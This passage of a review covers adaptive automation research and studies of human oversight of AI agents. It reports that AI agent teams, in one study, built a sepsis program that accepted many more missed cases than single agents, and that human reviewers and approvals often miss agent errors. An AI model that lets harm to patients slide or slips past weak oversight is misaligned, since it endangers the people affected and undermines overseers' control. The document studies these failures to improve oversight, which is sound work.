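Something has to set off each change. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, collected seven conference papers from a US Navy research programme on adaptive automation. One of them, by Hilburn and colleagues, describes four kinds of trigger:

| Trigger | What sets off the change | An example with the invoice agent |
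|---|---|---|
| Performance model | A prediction that people will do badly at this point, which can be as simple as a schedule | The clerk takes over the checking every Tuesday morning |
| Critical event | Something happens outside | A supplier reports a missing payment, and the agent stops paying alone |
| Measured performance | The person's results fall below a set score | The clerk misses two of five planted errors and goes back to checking by hand |
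| Physiological signs | Brain activity or heart rate suggests that the person is overloaded or bored | The clerk wears a sensor, which few clerks would accept |

According to Hilburn and colleagues, critical events are the easiest trigger to build, but they don't reflect how the person is coping. Measurements of the person can reflect this if they are accurate. A trigger based on a model requires designers to anticipate every situation, which is hard when someone is doing several tasks at once.

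A measured trigger also needs a threshold. O'Hara and Higgins (2020), in *Adaptive Automation*, a review for the US nuclear regulator, point out that if a score crosses a single threshold every few seconds, the allocation will change just as often. Physiological signals make this worse because they fluctuate quickly. One solution is to set two thresholds some distance apart, so that automation starts when the score falls below the lower one and ends only when it rises above the higher one.

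The designer then decides how much of the function to hand over. The Navy programme distinguished between handing over a whole task, handing over part of it, and changing how the person does it, for instance by replacing a hand control with voice commands. The agent could check all the payments or only the domestic ones, or it could leave the checking to the clerk and sort the list by risk.

Invocation authority is the right to change the allocation during the task. Hilburn and colleagues call it executive logic when the pilot has the final say, and emergency logic when the system acts without asking. Under the FAA standard, automation must never remove the user from command, and it may block an override only when there is no time for a person to decide. O'Hara and Higgins also report Inagaki and Sheridan's suggestion that people can accept a machine that does what they failed to do, but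 may resist one that stops them from doing what they want. For example, a clerk might welcome an agent that pays a forgotten bill an hour before the deadline, but resent one that blocks a transfer the clerk has just typed.

### Ten minutes of manual monitoring

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy published the best-known experiment on adaptive automation in 1996. Their earlier account, written with Hilburn and included in the volume Morrison edited, gives the design and the numbers.

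The experiment began from a problem that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had found in a simulated cockpit. People without pilot training steered and balanced the fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges, and they were supposed to catch any malfunctions the automation missed. They detected over 75% of malfunctions when they monitored the gauges themselves, but only about 32% of those the automation missed when they were backing it up. The drop appeared after about 20 minutes. Pilots showed the same pattern, but their detection rate fell less, from about 70% to 55%.

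Another experiment tested whether a period of manual work would help. Eighteen non-pilots did the same tasks for three 30-minute sessions, each divided into three ten-minute blocks. A control group had automated monitoring in all nine blocks. A second group took over the monitoring in block 5, regardless of performance. In a third group, people took over in block 5 only if they had been detecting too few failures; Hilburn and colleagues give the cut-off as 57%. After ten minutes, a warning appeared and the automation resumed.

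All three groups detected about 35% of failures in the first four blocks. After the manual block, the two adaptive groups averaged about 62%, while the control group stayed much lower. In the earlier experiment, the detection rate was roughly 40 percentage points higher when people monitored by hand than when they backed up the automation, so ten minutes of manual work recovered about two thirds of that difference.

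The benefit faded over the following blocks, so the researchers ran another experiment in which people took over twice, in blocks 5 and 8 of 12. Detection stayed well above its starting level. Pilots also detected more failures after a manual block.

The sample was small, with eighteen people in three groups, but the effect was large and it recurred. Its cause is less certain. Nothing changed for the control group in block 5, so the manual block may have helped because people practised the monitoring or because it broke the monotony. The experiment also doesn't show whether measuring each person is better than following a schedule. The two adaptive groups did about equally well, but the average was 35% and the cut-off was 57%, so the performance rule probably switched most people to manual control anyway.

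For the invoice agent, the equivalent would be for the clerk to spend a morning comparing account numbers with the original invoices before going back to reviewing the agent's checks. This could help, but people in the experiment still missed 38% of failures after their manual block, so a company shouldn't rely on it to protect large transfers.

### Automating one function at a time

Those experiments switched only monitoring between the person and the system. In *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002) tested whether it matters which function is switched.

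Forty students acted as air traffic controllers. Aircraft flew toward the centre of a radar screen, and a student had to find each one and clear it to land before it arrived or collided with another. Clearing an aircraft took two clicks and at least 30 seconds. Most of the screen was hidden, so students searched it by moving a small window. One group of eight always worked manually. In each of the other four groups, the system could automate one of the four stages in the 2000 model:

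| Stage | What the automation did |
|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Moved the window across the screen in a spiral |
| Analysing information | Showed a table with each aircraft's speed, distance and risk of collision |
| Choosing an action | Showed a table of aircraft in the order in which to clear them |
| Carrying out the action | Issued the clearance after one click instead of two |

The students also watched a gauge on a second screen and corrected its pointer when it strayed. Their score on the gauge indicated how much attention they had to spare. The automation came on when the score fell one standard deviation (a measure of how much scores normally vary) below the student's average in training, and went off when the score rose to one standard deviation above it. The students were not warned before a switch. An experimenter heard a signal through an earpiece and quietly pressed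 a key.

Students in the group with automated action cleared the largest share of aircraft while the automation was on, although the differences between groups were only marginally significant. In the second of two 20-minute trials, they also did better during their manual minutes than the group that always worked manually. During automation, the groups with automated acquisition or action had higher gauge scores than the group with automated analysis. Kaber and colleagues concluded that people adapt more easily when automation of sensing and acting switches on and off than when automation of analysis and decisions does.

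The analysis group also shows how a trigger can backfire. The system turned on the table to relieve overloaded students, but reading it seems to have drawn their attention away from the gauge. They then found it hard to reach the gauge score that would have switched the table off. An approval screen that shows the clerk extra detail whenever work piles up could have the same effect.

The conclusion about sensing and acting is stronger than the evidence supports. Groups with automated analysis or decisions dealt with six aircraft at a time, while those with automated acquisition or action had five. Kaber and colleagues chose these numbers after pilot tests to even out the workload, but the difference makes it hard to compare the shares of aircraft each group cleared. The analysis and decision aids also gave students another table to read, whereas the other two kinds of automation removed a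 chore. The results may depend more on that than on which stage was automated.

*Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control* (Perry, Segall and Kaber, 2005) used a more realistic simulation, with two airports and commands for slowing, holding and redirecting aircraft. Eight people each worked in all five conditions. The automation also differed. For example, under automated action, the airport tower took over any aircraft within 20 nautical miles of the centre of the screen. Three times in each trial, the screen went blank and people answered nine questions about each of the three aircraft that mattered most at that moment.

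| Automated function | While the automation was on | During manual periods |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | More aircraft landed than with automated analysis | More landings than with automated choice or action |
| Analysing information | Fewest aircraft landed | More landings than with automated choice or action |
| Choosing an action | More aircraft landed than with automated analysis, but more came into conflict | Fewer landings, but a lighter workload |
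| Carrying out the action | More aircraft landed than with automated analysis, and the gauge score was higher | Fewer landings |

People also gave the most accurate answers about basic facts, such as what an aircraft was doing, when the system acquired information for them.

These results don't show a clear split between sensing and acting, on the one hand, and thinking, on the other. Automated action was associated with the best performance during manual minutes in 2002, but with some of the worst in 2005. More aircraft landed while choice was automated than while analysis was, though Perry and colleagues note that automated choice also stayed on for longer. Information acquisition was the only function whose automation did well throughout. The two experiments suggest that it matters which function is automated, but the results depended so much on the form of the automation that a designer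 couldn't use them to rank functions for another system.

Kaber and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment, from 1997, in which a fixed schedule turned different levels of automation on and off. Low and intermediate levels produced better performance and awareness than either fully manual or fully automatic control, and people reported less workload when the automated periods were longer. But the schedule changed planning and decisions together with monitoring and action, so the experiment could not isolate the effect of any one function.

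Kaber and Endsley (2004) varied the level of automation and its timing together. Johnson (2025) summarises the result as better performance and support for awareness with intermediate and adaptive automation than at either extreme. Perry and colleagues report that awareness in that study was better when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring and carrying out actions. This agrees with the box-clearing experiment, in which people knew more about the situation when the computer made some of the choices, but it fits poorly with the air traffic results. Perry and colleagues had expected a different result from their more complex task, because people might rely on the recommendations and stop watching the radar.

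### Who should start the change?

Many designers assume that the user should control the allocation. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, tested a version of this assumption at North Carolina State University with an air traffic task, the same four stages and another forty people. In one trial the computer suggested each change and waited for the person to accept it, and in the other it imposed the change. Clamann expected suggestions to hurt performance when the computer automated analysis or decisions, because answering them would burden people already thinking hard. But people performed better during automated periods when the computer had suggested the change than when it had imposed it, and there was no sign that this depended on which function was automated. However, the forty people were spread over four kinds of automation and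 a manual group, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between functions.

People who control the switch may also use it at different times than a computer would, which makes a fair comparison difficult. Hilburn and colleagues addressed this with a yoked design. One person chose when to automate a steering task for two minutes, and another person later received the automation at exactly the same moments, so any difference between them would come from having the choice. In a preliminary analysis, automation slightly worsened performance in both conditions, but less so when people chose for themselves.

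Performance also got worse as the number of switches in a 20-minute session increased from 3 to 10. In an earlier experiment with 24 people and ten-minute blocks, Hilburn and colleagues had found no ill effect from returning to manual control. They concluded that an allocation can change too often as well as too rarely.

Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues, in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, compared adaptive with adaptable automation directly. People in a simulated cockpit steered, managed fuel and watched for automation failures. In the adaptive system, sensors on the scalp recorded three bands of brain waves, and the computer calculated an engagement index:

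engagement = 20 × beta / (alpha + theta)

A higher value indicates that the person is more engaged. Every two seconds, the computer recalculated the index from the previous 20 seconds and switched the steering between manual and automatic to keep engagement steady. In the adaptable system, people pressed the space bar whenever they wanted ten seconds of automatic steering. Both experiments included yoked partners, who received someone else's pattern of switches. Afterwards everyone rated their workload:

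| Who or what controlled the switching | Average workload rating |
|---|---|
| The person's own brain signals | 58.6 |
| Another person's brain signals | 63.3 |
| The person, with the space bar | 73.5 |
| Another person, with the space bar | 60.5 |

Workload was 20% lower with the adaptive system than with the adaptable one, and performance did not differ significantly. The last two rows suggest that the extra effort with the adaptable system came from having to decide when to use the automation. Yoked partners had exactly the same amount of automatic steering as the people who pressed the space bar, but their workload was 13 points lower and they managed the fuel better.

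The brain signals had less effect than the comparison suggests. People who received another person's pattern reported only slightly more workload than those whose own signals controlled the steering, and the difference was not significant. The signals may have helped people inclined to trust automation too readily, who had better situation awareness when the switching followed their own brain activity. Otherwise, the adaptive system seems to have helped mainly because nobody had to operate it.

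The automation also helped for only ten seconds at a time, so people had to decide again almost immediately. Most used it only about 7% of the time. A clerk who makes one decision for the whole morning would spend much less effort deciding.

This makes Bailey and colleagues' result easier to reconcile with Clamann's. In Clamann's experiment the computer detected when help might be useful and the person only had to answer, whereas in Bailey's, people had to monitor their own performance as well as the instruments. As in Clamann's experiment, the invoice system could monitor the backlog and suggest that the agent take over the matching for the afternoon, and the clerk could say no.

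### Surprise, interruption and lost context

A change of allocation is only safe if the person knows about it. O'Hara and Higgins cite research showing that operators monitor such changes poorly, often don't realise one has happened, and struggle particularly with systems that have many modes. Suppose the company lets its agent pay small invoices without approval whenever more than fifty are waiting. A clerk who hasn't noticed the switch might leave a doubtful invoice in the queue, expecting to deal with it at approval, and the agent would pay it.

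Announcing the change also has a drawback, because it interrupts the user. The FAA standard advises against interruptions during busy periods or at critical moments, but a system that responds to workload makes most of its changes when people are busy. Relying on users to request changes also adds to their work at those times. O'Hara and Higgins note that overloaded operators sometimes don't ask for automation because asking is one more thing to do.

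Even a person who knows about the change may lack the context to take over. In Perry and colleagues' experiment, people landed fewer aircraft in manual periods after the system had been recommending decisions. The researchers suggest that people had worked with the recommendations in mind and needed time to return to finding conflicts themselves.

Those people could still see the aircraft. A clerk who takes back a half-finished batch of payments has to find out which transfers the bank accepted, which it rejected, and which the agent was holding back and why. Otherwise, the clerk could pay one supplier twice and another not at all.

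### From a short session to a working day

Each trial in Perry and colleagues' experiment took about 50 minutes, and the cockpit sessions were shorter, but an agent may run all day. If the clerk needed manual work as often as people had it between blocks 5 and 8, which was ten minutes in every thirty, an eight-hour day would include 2 hours and 40 minutes of it, taking up much of the time the agent saves. Longer gaps between periods of manual work might be enough for invoices, but the cockpit experiments don't show how long those gaps could be.

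The errors would also have to be frequent enough to notice. In Bailey and colleagues' second experiment, the automation missed either 10% or 35% of the problems it was supposed to correct. People caught about 91% of its failures when it was less reliable and 80% when it was more reliable. An agent that misreads one account number in a thousand is far more reliable than either version of that automation. A clerk who spends a morning checking a dozen invoices by hand will almost certainly find nothing wrong, and may go back to the approval screen trusting the agent more than before. The period of manual control in the cockpit gave people malfunctions to find, so a company that wants the same benefit would probably have to plant some errors.

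Planting errors would also let a company use measured performance as a trigger. The researchers could calculate a detection rate because they had created the malfunctions themselves. A company knows about the errors its clerk caught and the ones suppliers complained about, but not how many went undetected. Until it can measure the detection rate reliably, a fixed schedule is more practical.

An agent's own confidence could also trigger a handover. The public-sector agent that Safin and Balta describe works this way when it sends doubtful documents to an expert. The experiments above don't test this, because their triggers depended on the person, the clock or a preset rule. Confidence would help with a smudged invoice if the agent detects that it can't read a digit, but not if it misreads the digit with high confidence. The company would therefore still need some handovers that don't depend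 on the agent's confidence.

Finally, a function has to be easy to resume. Steering and monitoring gauges are easy to resume because the person can see the current state and act on it within seconds. Checking an account number against an invoice is similar, so the clerk can take it over at almost any time. Planning is harder to hand back midway because earlier choices limit the remaining options. The company could hand planning back only between batches, after the bank has confirmed the last payment and before the agent starts on the next schedule.

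## Controlled experiments with AI agents

The automation in the cockpit and radar experiments did fixed jobs. An AI agent writes its own plan and chooses its own actions, so a person can step in at more points, and a mistake at one point can spoil everything after it. Since 2025, a few experiments have varied human involvement in one function of an agent's work while keeping the rest the same, which is the kind of evidence people need to fill in an allocation profile.

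### Planning and execution, varied separately

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people an AI agent as a daily assistant. They varied two things independently: whether people could edit the agent's plan, and whether they could oversee its execution. Each of the four combinations had 60 to 64 people. This is how often the agent carried out its tasks correctly:

| | Agent executes alone | Person oversees execution |
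|---|---|---|
| Agent's plan stands | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

The agent began by writing a numbered plan. Participants with access to the plan could add, delete, reword or split steps. The software then turned each main step into a single action, such as setting an alarm or paying a credit card. Participants who oversaw execution saw each action before it ran and could let it proceed, send the agent written feedback, or pick a different action and fill in the details themselves. Participants could not return to the plan once execution had begun. The experiment ran in a simulation, so the agent moved no real money. Participants earned an extra £0.05 for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

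All participants did the same six tasks. The agent's plans were faulty for exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking a television repair, and correct for setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan. He et al. rated each plan from 1 to 5 and counted an execution as correct if it achieved the task's goal, even with harmless extra steps.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model now several generations old. Even with a top-rated plan, it got about a third of its tasks wrong. Those error rates are out of date, but the experiment's design is still useful for showing which kind of human involvement catches which kind of error.

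Letting people edit the plans made them slightly worse on average. Plans scored 3.8 when people left them alone and 3.6 or 3.7 when people could edit them. The differences in execution accuracy were too inconsistent to support the researchers' prediction that involving people would improve it.

He and colleagues also report higher averages for the two groups that could edit plans, 50% and 58% instead of 47% and 56%. Both sets of figures are correct, but the higher ones leave out every run in which editing had lowered the plan's quality, because the researchers wanted to study execution separately. The lower figures are the right ones for a company deciding whether to let people edit plans, since they include those runs.

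### Where the error was

The averages hide large differences between tasks. Three of the tasks show why:

| Task | The agent's error | No involvement | Execution only | Planning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | Two transactions in one step of the plan | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Trip to Japan | Correct plan, wrong itinerary chosen | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Alarms | Usually none | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |

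In the currency task, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and then sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into one main step. Because the software turned each step into one action, the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. People who oversaw only the execution could correct the purchase but had no way to add the missing sale, so none of them succeeded. People who could edit the plan could have fixed it by splitting the step, but few did.

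This fault is partly a product of the experiment. The plan included both of the requested transactions, so anyone checking it had to remember from the tutorial that a step could produce only one action. But an agent can easily leave something out of a plan for other reasons. If the invoice agent's weekly schedule omits a supplier, a clerk who approves transfers one at a time will see nothing wrong with any of them.

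For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that conflicted with the request and then booked hotels to match. Editing the plan couldn't prevent this. Overseeing execution gave people a chance to choose another itinerary, and success rose, but only from 6% to 23%.

In the alarm task, the user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except on Thursday, when it should ring at 8:00 p.m. The agent's plan was correct, and the agent succeeded 95% of the time when it worked alone. Letting people edit the plan without overseeing execution reduced the success rate to 75%. The edits seem to have caused the drop, because success was 94% in the runs where editing had not made the plan worse. Across all tasks, people deleted steps 394 times, although only the television repair plan had a main step that needed deleting. Some of those deletions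 probably removed details the agent needed.

He et al. conclude that involvement in execution helps more consistently than involvement in planning, but their figures support this only weakly. With the agent's plan unchanged, overseeing execution raised success in the trip task by 17 percentage points, but success was 2 to 7 points lower in four of the other five tasks. These small drops may be due to chance. The trip task is good evidence that overseeing execution can catch an execution error, but the experiment doesn't show that it helps when there is no such error.

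A single autonomy level would probably not distinguish "planning only" from "execution only", but only planning access could rescue the currency exchange, and only execution access could rescue the trip. The company therefore needs to know where its agent tends to fail before deciding where to put a person.

### People trusted nearly every plan

Before execution, participants said whether they trusted the plan to lead to a correct outcome. He et al. counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a top-rated plan or distrusted any other plan. In every condition, trust was calibrated on average only 50% or 51% of the time.

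Participants' trust was calibrated in 75% to 97% of cases for the three tasks with correct plans, but in only 3% to 27% for the three with faulty plans. Most participants seem to have trusted nearly all the plans rather than guessed. Someone who trusted every plan would score exactly 50%, since half of the original plans were correct. One participant who could edit plans wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

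The measure is a little unfair to the participants. The credit card plan lacked a step for finding the full card number, but the agent completed the task in 78% of runs when it worked alone. A participant who trusted this plan was usually right about the outcome, yet the researchers counted that trust as miscalibrated. The trip plan had a top rating, but the agent failed in 94% of fully automatic runs. The result therefore shows that people seldom notice a flaw in a plausible plan, but it is weaker evidence about how well they predict what the agent will do.

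Taking part in planning or execution also made the work harder. Editing plans increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, while overseeing execution affected effort and how people rated their own performance. People were less confident in the stage they had taken part in. Their calibration did not improve, so the added doubt did not help them tell good plans from bad ones. A clerk who reviews both the payment schedule and every transfer might therefore end the day more tired and less confident without catching more errors.

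### A safety lead for a team of agents

An error can also go undetected because nobody on a team has the job of looking for it. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in teams of only AI agents. It tested which agents should hold the safety function, so the results don't directly show how well a person would oversee such a team.

In the two programming tasks, a project manager agent divided the job into eight parts and gave each to a coder agent. The researchers compared this team with one agent that did the whole job. They tested five Anthropic models, using the same model for every agent in a team, and typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

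In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. No program could meet both goals. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatments, this would cost 27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500 = $144,500, or $1,445 per patient. The agents had to decide how many missed cases to accept in return for lower costs.

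Teams generally accepted more missed sepsis cases than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the other programming task, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't assume that a team will behave as a single agent did in testing, or that results from one kind of job will hold for another.

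Srinivasan and colleagues then tried different ways to close the gap. In one, the project manager made one coder the safety lead, with responsibility for the finished system and permission to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety specification before dividing the work and shared it with every coder. The table shows how much each change raised the safety score compared with the ordinary team, averaged across models:

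| Change | Sepsis (points) | News (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Safety specification | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Both | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| One agent in place of the team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The combination was the most reliable change. The safety lead alone helped greatly in the sepsis task, but its effect in the news task was too small to distinguish from zero. The group chat's effect in the sepsis task was not statistically significant either.

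Review by other agents did not reliably close the gap. The researchers required a reviewer to approve each coder's part, and tried dedicated reviewers, coders reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. They also told some reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. In the sepsis task, telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety and should fix any problem they saw, wherever it came from, didn't help enough. Those coders had much the same duty as the safety lead, so it seems to matter that one agent has safety as its own job.

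The researchers attribute the gap between teams and single agents to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem for someone else. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, noticed harm to patients and tried to fix it. In the sepsis task, these three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap and 76% of the safety lead's benefit. They accounted for only 6% of the specification's benefit, which probably came from making each coder more cautious. In the news task, they accounted for 16% of the gap. The researchers observed these behaviours and did not assign them at random, so the percentages don't prove what caused the gap.

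A third task gives more support for having a lead. Teams wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically doubtful requests such as getting around sanctions. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the proposals' ethics score above that of proposals written by a single agent.

The safety lead ran on the same model as the coders but still helped in the sepsis task, probably because it checked the whole system and the others did not. The experiment included no mixed-model teams, so it can't show how many errors the lead shared with the coders.

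The safety score also leaves out the downside of caution. A program that catches more sepsis cases usually treats more healthy patients too. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's choice as their standard, but a hospital might want a different balance between missed cases and unnecessary treatment.

### Reviewing finished work

Many people see an agent's work only when it is finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of review with 36 people who knew some Python. Each person used a coding agent for six small programming tasks. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic checks fail in another two, and had a silent defect that passed those checks in the last two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

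People readily identified faulty code when the checks failed, but they fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's confidence is therefore a poor test of whether a review has worked.

People who knew Python well caught more silent defects, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners 17%, although one group had only seven people and the other six. A company choosing someone to review its agent's payments should probably prioritize bookkeeping skill over expertise in AI agents.

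Successful reviews took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for unsuccessful ones. This is partly because repairing a defect after finding it takes extra time, so a minimum review time wouldn't necessarily help. Heart and breathing measurements from a fitness watch did not differ between people who caught defects and people who missed them, which is another reason to doubt that a sensor could detect when an invoice system's clerk has stopped paying attention.

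After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants their results. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. Everyone received this feedback, so practice may explain some or all of the improvement. Seeing a visible failure had no clear effect on later reviews overall. Participants caught half of the silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but the pattern resembles the fading benefit of manual work in the cockpit experiments.

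Showing people more of what an agent did may not be enough to help them catch its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies in which people checked an agent's work from a list of the agent's steps. They missed errors and felt overwhelmed by long lists. A redesigned display helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. A company that judged the display by its users' confidence would therefore overestimate its benefit.

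### When to check, and who asks

A person can also check an agent's work before it is finished. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) tests this in an experiment with 48 people and a simulated agent. Checking at intermediate points reduced completion time by 13.54% compared with confirming only at the end, and 81% of participants preferred it.

Early checks save time because later steps often depend on earlier ones. Suppose an agent takes ten steps of one minute each and makes a mistake in step 3. If the user finds it at the end, the agent has to repeat steps 3 to 10, so the job takes 18 minutes. If the user finds it after step 5, the agent repeats only three steps before continuing, and the job takes 13 minutes. Each check also takes time, so checking after every step could take more time than it saves. This assumes that the user will notice the mistake, which people in the other experiments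 often failed to do.

*Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four oversight strategies with 48 people and an agent that worked on live websites. The agent took fewer problematic actions under strategies based on planning, but people's ability to stop the ones that still occurred did not improve as much. A control that helps prevent errors may therefore do little to help people correct them.

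Live supervision can create problems of its own. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examines agents that encounter dark patterns, interface designs that manipulate people into choices they might not otherwise make. Human supervision helped avoid them, but supervisors had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen. They became less aware of the dark patterns, worked harder and felt less in control.

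In *Human Tool*, Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) varied whether the person or the AI agent led the task. In one condition, each of 32 participants led and called on the AI when they wanted help. In the other, the agent led and asked the person for specific judgements, information or permission. They report better performance when the agent led, and less workload on the kind of task where AI has the advantage. But the agent that led also had a profile of each person's abilities and preferences, and instructions to ask questions in a natural and encouraging way. Those features may have helped as much as the change of leader.

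### What the larger systems cannot separate

Some of the most complete designs for working with agents provide weak evidence about individual functions because they change several at once. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) presents a document editor in which researchers and an agent share a plan and assign each step to one or the other. The shared plan is very close to an allocation profile that people can change while they work. In a study, 16 researchers found Cocoa easier to steer than a chatbot with the same underlying agent, but no easier to use and no more useful overall. They mostly accepted the agent's division of labour, reassigning only 17% of steps.

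Cocoa differed from the chatbot in both planning and execution. Feng, Pu and colleagues acknowledge that a chatbot with an editable plan would have helped separate the two effects.

*Magentic-UI* (2025) describes another system that combines shared planning, help during the task, approval of actions and checking of results. On a set of difficult questions, its success rate rose from 30.3% to 51.9% when a second language model played a helpful user with extra information about each task. The simulated user commented on plans, answered the agent's questions and supplied an answer when the agent had none, so the experiment doesn't show which kind of help caused the improvement.

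The same paper reports a study of 12 people using the system, with no comparison group. Several wanted to approve risky actions such as payments and emails, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping basket.

### Functions without a test of their own

These experiments cover some rows of an allocation profile much better than others:

| Function or decision | Whether these experiments isolate it |
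|---|---|
| Planning | Yes, by letting some people edit the agent's plan |
| Carrying out actions | Yes, by letting some people approve or correct each step |
| Verification | Partly, with people reviewing code and agents reviewing other agents |
| Timing of checks | Yes, by comparing intermediate and final confirmation |
| Gathering information | No |
| Communication | No |

The table leaves out the limits that people set before an agent starts. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) identifies these limits as one of four forms of oversight by software developers, alongside joint planning, live monitoring and later review. Researchers have begun to study them too. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) uses a test of 18 actions, 11 that the task requires and 7 that overreach.

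The entry for verification is "partly" because none of the experiments gave the same errors to a person, a second AI model and an ordinary program. A company can't tell from these experiments whether its clerk, another agent or the bank's name check would catch the most wrong account numbers. The lack of a test for communication also matters because the invoice agent writes to suppliers without review, and the experiments don't show how many bad promises a clerk would catch by reading the messages first.

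He and colleagues also come closest to testing a whole profile, because they tested two functions with two settings each. Adding verification and communication, also with two settings each, would give 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 conditions. This would take 992 participants at their experiment's average of 62 per condition. Researchers are therefore likely to keep testing one or two functions at a time, and a company that combines their results will have to check for itself how the functions affect one another.

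## Usage records and surveys of people who delegate to agents

People who use agents at work decide for themselves which functions to oversee, whereas in an experiment the researcher decides. Companies that sell agents can see these choices in their records. Researchers have also surveyed people about what they delegate and what they would like to delegate.

### Who decides what in a programming session

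Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 sessions in which some 235,000 people used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. To protect privacy, no researcher read the transcripts. A language model read them instead and acted as a classifier, a program that sorts material into categories. It worked in three steps:

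1. It listed the meaningful decisions in the session.
2. It sorted them into planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) and execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run).
3. It credited each decision to the user or to Claude.

On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions in a session but only 20% of the execution decisions.

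A single autonomy score would hide this split. Suppose two sessions each contain 10 planning decisions and 20 execution decisions:

| | Planning decisions by the agent | Execution decisions by the agent | Agent's share of all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session A | 3 of 10 | 16 of 20 | 63% |
| Session B | 9 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 63% |

Session A matches the averages in the study. Its user chose what to build and left most of the coding to the agent. The user in session B let the agent choose what to build, then made half of the decisions about how to build it. If the agent misunderstands what the program is for, the user in session A is more likely to prevent the mistake. The score can also rise without the user giving up any control. If session A needed 40 execution decisions instead of 20, and the work was divided in the same way, the agent would make 35 of 50 decisions and the score would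 rise to 70%.

The number of actions the agent takes between instructions also varies with who makes the decisions. Claude took about 10 actions per instruction on average, but about 8 when users made over 80% of the execution decisions and about 16 when Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. People who delegate planning therefore tend to have fewer natural opportunities to check the work.

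However, two numbers give only a coarse profile. Deciding what counts as done is classed as planning and running the tests as execution, so neither number shows who checked the result. The percentages also depend on how the classifier assigns credit, which is difficult when, for instance, the agent proposes three approaches and the user picks one. Anthropic reports that its classifiers agreed with a stronger model on the majority of sessions, but the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to serve as a reliable standard. The company also left out sessions in which Claude Code runs inside automated software without a conversation, where users probably make far fewer decisions.

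*The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), a study of how developers supervise programming agents, also finds that they concentrate their effort on planning. Some have the agent interview them for missing details, and some compare plans from several agents to find weak assumptions. In the plan-then-execute experiment, by contrast, participants received a finished plan. People who help write a plan may be better at noticing its flaws, but neither study tests this.

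Knowledge of the subject seems to matter more than a background in programming. The classifier also rated how well each user understood the task. An accountant who had never used Python, but could specify which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce, would count as an expert. Novices' sessions ended in success backed by evidence such as passing tests 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for intermediate users and above. This agrees with the code review experiment, in which knowledge of Python helped people catch defects and experience with AI agents did not. But the same model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript, so it may have labeled some users experts because their sessions went well.

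### Approving and interrupting

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before it changes a file or runs a command, but users can turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that use of full automatic approval rises with experience, from roughly 20% of sessions among users with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. This setting removes the user's approval without necessarily replacing it with another check, unlike the mode described in Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, in which a classifier reviews each action before it runs.

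Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is a stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops. A typical session has about four turns, so new users interrupted about once every five sessions and experienced users about once every three.

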